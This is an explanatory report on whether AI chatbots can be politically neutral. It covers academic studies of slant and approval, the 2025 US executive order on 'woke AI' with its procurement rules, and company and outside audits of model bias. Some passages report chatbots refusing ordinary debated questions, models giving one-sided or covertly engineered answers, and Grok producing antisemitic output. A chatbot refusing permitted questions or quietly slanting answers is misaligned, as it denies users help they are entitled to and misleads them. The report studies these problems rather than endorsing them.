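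Experts who write editorial rules take a different view of refusal. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts wrote a separate standard for each type of request, following norms from news outlets, government agencies and political institutions. Under these standards, a chatbot asked for the case for cutting police funding is neutral if it makes the case but not if it refuses. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, also relies on experts' editorial standards, which an AI judge applies. Both evaluations are based on the premise that no single score can capture neutrality. A Republican who saw only the chatbot's case for cutting police funding, and not the user's request for it, might well call it biased.

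### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues give several further reasons why a chatbot cannot be truly neutral. A chatbot that treats opposing views with respect is committed to tolerance, which is a political value. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral either, because moderates hold political positions too. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also impossible to confirm, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure what the chatbot's developer intended.

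They also point to technical obstacles. The people who produce training data and rate answers during training have their own political leanings. And because models generate text partly at random, a model that was neutral on average could still sometimes give a biased answer.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they do not show that all answers are equally biased. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. They rate each on whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints and respectful of users' control over what they see, and none meets all five criteria.

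| Approximation | What it involves | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information but no direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users, and comparable topics, alike | User control |
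| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among many models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. If a Democrat and a Republican ask about police funding, they get the same answer under uniform neutrality, while under reflective neutrality each gets an answer that suits them. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT users with memory switched on got answers that were slightly more suited to them.

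Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations of neutrality several models from 2024 and early 2025 used. On political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 percent of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21 percent. The researchers thought chatbots should answer questions about universal human rights directly, but Anthropic's Claude presented several views 69 percent of the time and avoided the question 17 percent of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these, but developers still have to decide which questions call for balance.

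### Judging answers by perceived slant

Andrew Hall and the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models and had readers judge the slant of the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers head to head, making 180,126 judgments in all.

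Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Readers perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it leaves no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning.

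The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. A Google model now answered the death penalty question with strong arguments from both sides and noted that there was no consensus. The new answers tended to contain more words such as "complex" and "sides". Readers saw less left-wing slant in them, Republicans especially, and trusted them more. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models again.

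The larger effect on Republicans matters because they had seen more slant to begin with. Suppose Democrats place an answer 1 point to the left of neutral and Republicans place it 3 points to the left. A company can't satisfy both parties by shifting the answer to the right. A 1-point shift would satisfy Democrats but leave Republicans seeing a left-wing slant of 2 points, while a 3-point shift would satisfy Republicans but leave Democrats seeing a right-wing slant of 2 points. But an instruction that changes Republicans' perceptions more than Democrats' brings the two closer together, and adding the other side's arguments may have done that.

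Hall told Harrison that users may find a false answer neutral and a true one biased, and that a chatbot might seem biased if it claims to state only the facts. Hall also warned that a neutral stance can favour the status quo. For example, a chatbot that calls the death penalty a complex issue gives readers no reason to change the law where they live.

### Judging answers by both sides' approval

Stray and colleagues measured approval instead of slant, and grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 disputes that are mainly about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and excludes factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue, they assigned participants to a side based on their answer to one survey question that captured the main disagreement.

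The researchers took almost all of their 200 test questions from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Models from five companies each wrote a "default" answer of about 150 words to every question. OpenAI's GPT also wrote an answer arguing for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced response. This response had an opening, a short paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing that described the trade-offs without choosing a side. Each side came first half the time.

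Each participant read one answer on each of four issues and rated their agreement with several statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response." The researchers converted these five-point ratings to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. The last column shows the number of issues on which each answer achieved maximum equal approval.

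| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

Stray and colleagues applied their definition to each issue separately, but the averages show how it works. Grok's default answer drops out because the balanced response scores higher with both sides. Gemini's drops out because it ties with the balanced response among liberals and scores lower among conservatives. Llama's drops out in the same way when compared with Claude's. GPT's default answer remains because the only answer that liberals like more does much worse with conservatives. Of the five remaining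 answers, the balanced response wins because it has the smallest gap between the two sides, at 0.01, compared with 0.06 for Claude's default answer, 0.12 for GPT's, and more than 0.25 for each one-sided answer.

Grok's scores show why equal approval is not enough. They are as even as those of the balanced response, but about 0.08 lower on both sides. Conservatives gave Grok's answer and GPT's default answer the same score, 0.60, while liberals gave Grok's 0.61 and GPT's 0.72. If a company replaced answers like GPT's with answers like Grok's, it would almost eliminate the gap, but only by lowering liberals' approval without raising conservatives'.

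Grok's even average also includes leans on individual issues that cancel out. Its answers did better with the liberal side on abortion and affirmative action, and with the conservative side on deportation and transgender athletes. In the slant study a year earlier, both parties ranked Grok's maker, xAI, second for left-wing slant. The two studies used different versions of Grok, different questions and different measures, so it is unclear why the results differ.

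Stray and colleagues argue that equal approval fits Rawls's veil of ignorance. In the harvest example, Ana, who judges a rule by how it treats the worst-off, would choose the balanced response because even its less satisfied side gives it 0.68. Ben, who judges by the average, would choose it too. With an equal chance of being on either side, Ben could expect to give it 0.685, compared with 0.67 for Claude's default answer and 0.61 for either one-sided answer. On these figures, a veil could lead people with different values to the same answer.

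This agreement depends on the sides being similar in size. If four in five people were on the liberal side, GPT's default answer would have a higher average (0.696) than the balanced response (0.688), so Ben would switch and Ana would not. Stray and colleagues count both sides equally whatever their size, which gives each member of the smaller side more weight. They see this as protecting minorities, but a member of the larger side might call it unfair.

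At least one answer on every issue scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both, while abortion and health care were harder. People who disagreed about a policy could often approve of the same description of the dispute. The sides were based on people's positions, not their party, so the scores do not directly compare Democrats with Republicans.

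### The cost of balance

A balanced chatbot may lose users to one that agrees with them. Stray and colleagues estimated this risk by comparing approval of the balanced response with approval of one that argued only the participant's side. Average approval was lower for the balanced response, at 0.68 versus 0.74 among conservatives and 0.69 versus 0.75 among liberals, a drop of about 8 percent for each group. The drop was much larger on some issues, including abortion among conservatives (26 percent) and police funding among liberals (14 percent).

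Fairness ratings fell by at most 2 percent. This could mean that people recognise a balanced answer as fair even when they would prefer one that agrees with them. But it also means that they thought an answer arguing only their own side was about as fair as one that presented both. People who say they want fair answers may therefore be satisfied with one-sided answers that agree with them.

Approval was also lower when the question was charged, especially for the models' default answers. One such question was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Accepting the premise offends one side, but disputing it may offend the other. The experts in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* require chatbots to correct loaded premises without overcorrecting, but people on opposite sides may disagree about what counts as overcorrecting. Tests that use only neutral survey questions probably overstate how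 well chatbots do in real use.

Even PARETO may underestimate the problem, because participants read a stranger's question. People who ask a loaded question themselves usually believe its premise, so they may react more strongly when a chatbot disputes it.

### The hostile media effect

The balanced response did better than research on the news media might suggest. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians by Lebanese militiamen in Beirut refugee camps. The coverage raised the question of Israel's responsibility. The students rated the programmes from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased for Israel), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each side thought the same programmes favoured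 the other.

Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two causes. One is that partisans who think the facts overwhelmingly favour their side will find an even-handed report unfair, because it makes the other side's case look stronger than they think it is. The participant who told Stray and colleagues that there were not two sides to school vouchers was making this kind of complaint.

The two groups also perceived or remembered the programmes differently. Pro-Israeli students reported that 57 percent of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students put the figure at 26 percent. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for what each thought the programmes contained. Students who considered themselves well informed saw more bias against their side, so knowing more about a dispute may not make people better judges of neutrality.

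In a 2015 review, Perloff cites scores of later experiments and surveys extending these findings. Yet PARETO contains little evidence of the effect. Participants rated the balanced response very low in only 4 percent of cases. An AI model that classified their comments found complaints of one-sidedness in 45 percent of those cases, or about 2 percent of all ratings of balanced responses, even though the answers gave both sides equal space. More people may have seen some bias without rating the answer so harshly.

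One possible explanation is that many participants did not care enough about the issues. After the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues had supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rate articles about the campaign, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few had strong feelings about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the election. For the Beirut study, the researchers therefore recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student groups. Stray and colleagues assigned everyone, including people with weak opinions, to a side on four randomly chosen issues, so the averages could hide a strong effect among committed partisans. The large loss among conservatives on abortion fits this explanation, but it could also mean that people enjoy being agreed with more on that issue.

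The format probably helped too. The Stanford students judged half an hour of television from memory, whereas PARETO participants rated a short text that was still on the screen. They could see two paragraphs of equal length, which would have made it hard to believe that most of the answer was hostile.

The supposed author may also have mattered. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which partisans saw strong bias in an article about genetically modified food when they thought a journalist had written it, but not when they thought a student had. In the paper's own two experiments, 1,197 Americans read a balanced article on gun regulation. Those who thought AI had written it saw less bias against their own side than those who thought a journalist had. Oddly, this held only for people with negative or moderate attitudes toward AI. The experiments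 took place in late 2022, before chatbots became a familiar subject of partisan dispute, so people may be less willing now to assume that a machine is impartial.

### What PARETO did not test

Stray and colleagues changed the answers people read but did not try to change how they thought about the dispute. The results show a carefully written answer can win approval from both sides without an impartiality framing. They do not show whether a framing would raise approval further, or whether it would help on abortion, where balance reduced approval the most.

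The survey also asked participants only to imagine that an AI had given the answer, without naming the company. Real users know whether they are using Grok or ChatGPT, and many have heard politicians accuse one or the other of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct participants' misconceptions about economic policy. Afterward, 34 percent of those who had heard nothing about bias abandoned their misconception, compared with 22 percent of those who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. The study measured persuasion, not approval, but it suggests that people may judge the same balanced answer more harshly once they know who made it.

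Better wording may not overcome such distrust. In an experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), AI replaced biased words in left-leaning news articles, but conservative readers did not see significantly less bias. The researchers suspect that readers became defensive because the article came from an outlet they associated with the other side. AI models simulating these readers did respond to the new wording. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to rate new answers, after comparing their ratings with real people's. This result shows why that check is necessary, because a company that relied on simulations alone could think it had solved a problem its users still saw.

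The participants were paid volunteers in the United States, most of them women, with an average age of 40. Each read only one short answer per issue and could not ask a follow-up question. Regular users see many more answers. If every balanced answer had an independent 4 percent chance of getting a very low rating, someone who read 20 of them would have a 56 percent chance of strongly disliking at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰). But the dislikes probably cluster among people with strong views, so fewer users would be offended, though each of them more often.

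## What happened when governments and companies promised neutral AI?

Since 2025, the US government and several of the largest AI companies have promised chatbots that do not take political sides. Nobody can tell whether this impartial language increased or reduced partisan conflict, because there is no comparison group of similar countries or companies that made no promise. The record can show whether people who used the same word came to apply the same standard.

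### The executive order

President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025) on July 23, 2025. It applies only to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Its stated reason is that the government should hesitate to regulate private products but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

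Agencies may buy only models that developers built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when the reliable information is incomplete or conflicting.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

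DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) is the only example in the definition. The order's opening section uses the term broadly, to cover the suppression of facts about race or sex, changes to who appears in images, and ideas such as critical race theory and "transgenderism." David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. Because the only example comes from the left, people have good reason to expect the left to lose by the rule, so the order is a poor test of whether impartial language could work under better conditions.

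The neutrality principle is also narrower than it sounds. It bans judgments that developers encode on purpose, so a lean that a model picks up accidentally from its training data may not violate it. Companies can also comply by disclosing their evaluations, their specifications or the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. An openly progressive or conservative chatbot could arguably qualify, although the requirement to be nonpartisan suggests otherwise. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of openness "system transparency". Most people who ask for a neutral chatbot probably do not mean one whose bias is disclosed.

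### From principle to contract

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, explained how to apply the principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo dated December 11. Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For sensitive uses, they can ask for more, including system prompts and bias test results. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

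The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that OMB's director, Russell Vought, presented the memo as a way to increase trust. But the memo contains no standard test and no limit on acceptable slant. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company can choose its own definition of bias, test its model against that definition and submit the score.

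The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then worked through most of 2026 on a standard clause to write the principles into contracts. The clause's wording on neutrality kept changing during that time.

| Document | What it contains on neutrality |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Nonpartisan tools, with DEI as the example of a dogma |
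| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same principle without the DEI example |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same principle with the DEI example restored |
| GSA final clause, in force October 19, 2026 | No definition of neutrality; "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Pentagon memo, October 20, 2026 | Model contract language for enforcing both principles |

The March wording appears in JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. Contractors objected to it and to a revised draft in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes one trade coalition as writing that companies that only operate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality." The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued in a letter that language models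 produce probable answers, not certain ones, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Fisher and colleagues had given a similar technical reason why perfect neutrality is impossible.

The final clause largely met these objections. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. However, the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's answers substantially more biased. The clause also overrides a contractor's own conflicting policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of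 AI Contract Clause*.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles." *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who thought the shorter version left less room for political abuse but still worried that an administration with an agenda could interpret "objectivity" broadly.

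The argument over the clause became calmer when the GSA deleted its promise of neutrality. This is only weak evidence about partisan conflict, because the people who felt relieved were contractors, lawyers and civil liberties advocates, and the new clause included other changes they wanted, such as clearer rules on government data.

The Pentagon instead gave its purchasing officials templates for requesting and enforcing the two principles. In the same memo, dated the day after the GSA clause took effect, it reminded them that they had to comply with the White House directives. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), each part of the department can adapt the template language to the purchase. A company that sells the same model through the GSA and to the Army could therefore face two versions of a rule that comes from a single order.

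No agency appears to have ended a contract because a model's answers were politically slanted. The best-known clash with a supplier was over military use. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Trump called the company woke and radically left-wing, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The GSA then removed Anthropic from its contract programmes (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Anthropic sued, and Trump later said that he no longer considered it a security threat. Although Trump had described the company in partisan terms, even perfectly balanced answers from Claude would not have resolved the dispute.

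### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters point to things chatbots have done. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups, and a third that ruled out "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first was Google's Gemini, and Google apologised in 2024 and said it had overcorrected for diversity, according to Michigan Public. Supporters argue that developers put a social goal ahead of the truth and that taxpayers should not pay for the result. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said at the signing.

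Critics think the order would replace one form of ideological control with another. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) that companies would have to conform to the administration's positions, including those on climate change and transgender people. It says a company could do this by blocking questions on sensitive subjects, instructing the model to treat Trump's executive orders as authoritative, or training it on articles that deny climate science. It worries more about the last two methods, because the answers would sound neutral and users could not see how they had been engineered.

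Some of this disagreement is about facts, including whether companies slanted their chatbots deliberately. AI scholars told Michigan Public that there was no proof of this for any major chatbot, whereas Brookings describes chatbots as having leaned liberal historically, "and sometimes deliberately so." The Gemini episode could support either account, since Google meant to increase diversity but did not mean to produce Black founding fathers. The question matters because the order's ban depends on intent, and more disclosure about training would help settle it.

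More evidence would not settle the disagreement over values, because people who sincerely want an unbiased model can disagree about what counts as bias. The Brennan Center points out that language models tend to link words such as "Black" and "Muslim" with anger, and that a military model with this flaw might misidentify civilians as threats. The order's critics see training this association out of a model as removing bias, but an official who reads the order's definition of DEI broadly could see it as manipulating answers about race.

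Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice. The technologist Neil Sahota asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as political. If it does, a neutral chatbot should present both sides, but if it doesn't, the truth-seeking principle requires a plain answer. The order contains both principles but no method for deciding which one applies to a given question. People in the public-input exercises likewise endorsed both objectivity and showing all sides without saying how to choose between them.

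Critics object most strongly to who would decide what counts as neutral. The Center for Democracy and Technology called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could turn into a weapon. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said the GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people and might be code for content that officials have decided they dislike.

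The First Amendment protects viewpoints, but a government that buys a product can normally specify what it wants. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that, under Supreme Court precedent, the government cannot use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract. The Brennan Center imagines a case in which a model's answer offends the administration and goes viral, and officials threaten the company's contracts until it changes the model. That could penalise the company for its viewpoint, and many companies might give in to avoid a long lawsuit. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also objected to the order on First Amendment grounds.

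Supporters can answer that the order restricts only federal purchases and directs OMB to leave companies latitude in how they comply. The strength of this answer depends partly on whether companies build a separate version of their model for the government. If they use one model for everybody, a rule for federal employees also changes what a student hears about climate change, as the Brennan Center warns. If they build a separate version, as Sahota thought some might, the order would mostly control speech produced under the government contract, and the constitutional objection would be weaker.

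People on both sides seem to apply the standard selectively. Michigan Public contrasts the conservative outcry over Gemini with the reaction in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades. Few right-wing commentators responded, and days later xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is one reporter's observation, not a measured difference, but it fits the earlier evidence that people find it harder to hold to a principle when doing so would hurt their own side.

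Complaints also come from Democrats. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026), a campaign volunteer, describes asking ChatGPT who was running for Congress in Ohio's 7th district. The chatbot offered a "neutral side-by-side comparison," described the incumbent's committee posts and achievements, and noted that the challenger had no record in Congress. Even if each statement was accurate and relevant, a comparison built around experience in office favours the incumbent, in this race a Republican. Labandibar had an interest in the result, and a Republican challenger elsewhere would have the same grievance.

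### How three companies test themselves

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe political balance as a goal, but they look for different failures. Meta's published figures mostly concern refusals. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months before the executive order, it reported that the models declined fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for the previous version. It also reported that the models refused to help one side while helping the other on fewer than 1 percent of its test questions. Meta said Llama 4 still showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok did.

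OpenAI described a broader test in October 2025. It wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had a model check ChatGPT's answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, voicing its own political opinions, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers the most. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias.

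That last figure is weak evidence about political conversations, because people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. Suppose one reply in 1,000 dealt with contested politics. If 0.01 percent of all replies were biased and all of those were political, 10 percent of the political replies would be biased.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of mirror-image requests, such as one for an essay in favour of shifting police funding to social services and one for an essay against it. A model passes if it answers both with the same effort and quality. In November 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 94 and 95 percent for two Claude models, compared with 97 percent for Google's best model, 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4. Llama 4 looked much less balanced on this test than on Meta's, which counted unequal refusals but did not compare essays.

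By October 2026 Anthropic was claiming a 99 percent even-handedness score for its newer models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, notes that the announcement did not give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. The site wrote 36 pairs and used a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with a very high score but cannot confirm one. By a standard calculation, 34 passes out of 36 are compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 percent.

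### Outside audits in 2026

Three audits examined OpenAI's models in the months before the midterm elections, each with a different method. The table lists their results alongside the company's own estimate. The audits tested different versions of the models, so the rows do not show a trend.

| Who tested | What they asked for | What counted as slant | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Real ChatGPT traffic | Any of five faults | Under 0.01% of all replies |
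| Schaul, June 2026 | Answers to policy questions | Arguments for only one side | Nearly every answer gave only left-leaning arguments |
| Convovo, October 2026 | The name of one candidate to vote for | Picking one party more often | 97% of major-party picks were Democrats |
| Algorithms+Elections Project, November 2026 | Election information in users' own accounts | A lean that two AI judges could detect | Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side |

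Schaul tested chatbots for the Washington Post with the kind of questions that Westwood and the Stanford researchers had written for their study of perceived slant. The model behind ChatGPT gave only right-leaning arguments once. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers, and even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average than right-leaning ones. Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers, both sides in 47 percent, and only right-leaning arguments in none, according to 商傳媒. Vivek (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that the test also covered DeepSeek and Arya.

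Claude's result on the Post's test is compatible with Anthropic's 99 percent, even setting aside that the tests used different models. A chatbot could take the liberal position on all ten policy questions, yet write equally good essays for both sides whenever someone asks. It would show balance in none of its answers on the Post's test and in all of them on Anthropic's. A Republican who asks a plain question about police funding would get the liberal position, while a debate coach who needs material for two teams would get equally good essays for both.

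OpenAI's result is harder to explain by definitions alone, because the company itself lists covering only one side as a fault. The Post concluded that chatbots' leanings can conflict with their makers' promises. However, counting arguments cannot establish whether an omitted argument should have been included. When the evidence strongly favors one side, a one-sided answer might meet the order's truth-seeking principle but fail a test of balance.

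In the Convovo study, which had the most dramatic results, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the finding. Grok picked Republicans in 92 percent of the answers in which it chose a major-party candidate, not in 92 percent of races.

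The full counts appear in a Taiwanese report by 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (in English, "Does AI have party leanings too?").

| Answers out of 1,437 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other candidates | 13 | 24 |

Even with refusals included, GPT picked a Democrat in 75 percent of its answers and Grok picked a Republican in 66 percent, although the makers of both models face the same federal neutrality principle.

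It is less clear what ordinary users should conclude, because Convovo reached the models through the interface that software developers use. When the team put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused. The answers also depended on the set-up. When Convovo switched off web search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the team made both changes at once, nobody can tell whether Grok's answers changed because it lost its online sources or because the question was asked differently.

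A forced choice does not clearly break the executive order either. The neutrality principle allows judgments that the user asks for, and a user who demands a name is asking for a judgment. But the user did not specify a party, so one reader could call the picks permissible answers to a partisan request, and another could call them the hidden preference that the order was meant to remove.

The Princeton researchers used 160 users' own accounts instead of the developers' interface, and compared answers with memory on and off. They ran the comparison in the last four days before the election, in five states with competitive Senate races. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

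Most readers would not notice the average shift of 0.10 standard deviations, but individual answers could move much further. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, turning memory on changed the answer's rating from 0 to −3, and the new answer recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs, it changed the rating from −1.5 to 0, which moved the answer towards the user's side and also made it more neutral on the judges' scale.

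The AI judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers about voting, both given with memory on. The answers differed mainly in what they emphasised, not in their tone or sources. These results are preliminary, and the ratings come from AI judges, so they do not show whether Democrats and Republicans would have seen the same slant.

Factual errors, as well as political slant, can violate the order's principles. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's headline figure, a 90 percent failure rate on election questions, combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so a chatbot could fail by making mistakes that favoured neither party.

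### Where a common standard has appeared

Governments and companies that promised neutral AI did not agree on how to measure it. Meta counted refusals, Anthropic compared essays, OpenAI looked for five faults, and federal buyers asked for documents. One company's test could miss political slant in another company's model. If the government had published one set of questions and one way of scoring the answers, people could at least have argued about the same result.

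Chatbots have come closest to behaving alike on voting advice. The consumer apps from OpenAI and xAI both declined to answer Convovo's question, and ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate in the Princeton audit. A rule against endorsing candidates would suit the many people in both parties who have told pollsters they are uncomfortable using a chatbot to choose one. Such a rule is also easy to check, since anyone can see whether an answer names a person to vote for.

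The agreement covers little beyond that. Developers who build on the same companies' models can still get a recommendation, and a chatbot that endorses nobody still has to decide which facts about the candidates to present first. Labandibar objected to the neutral comparison ChatGPT offered her for Ohio's 7th district, even though it did not tell her whom to vote for.
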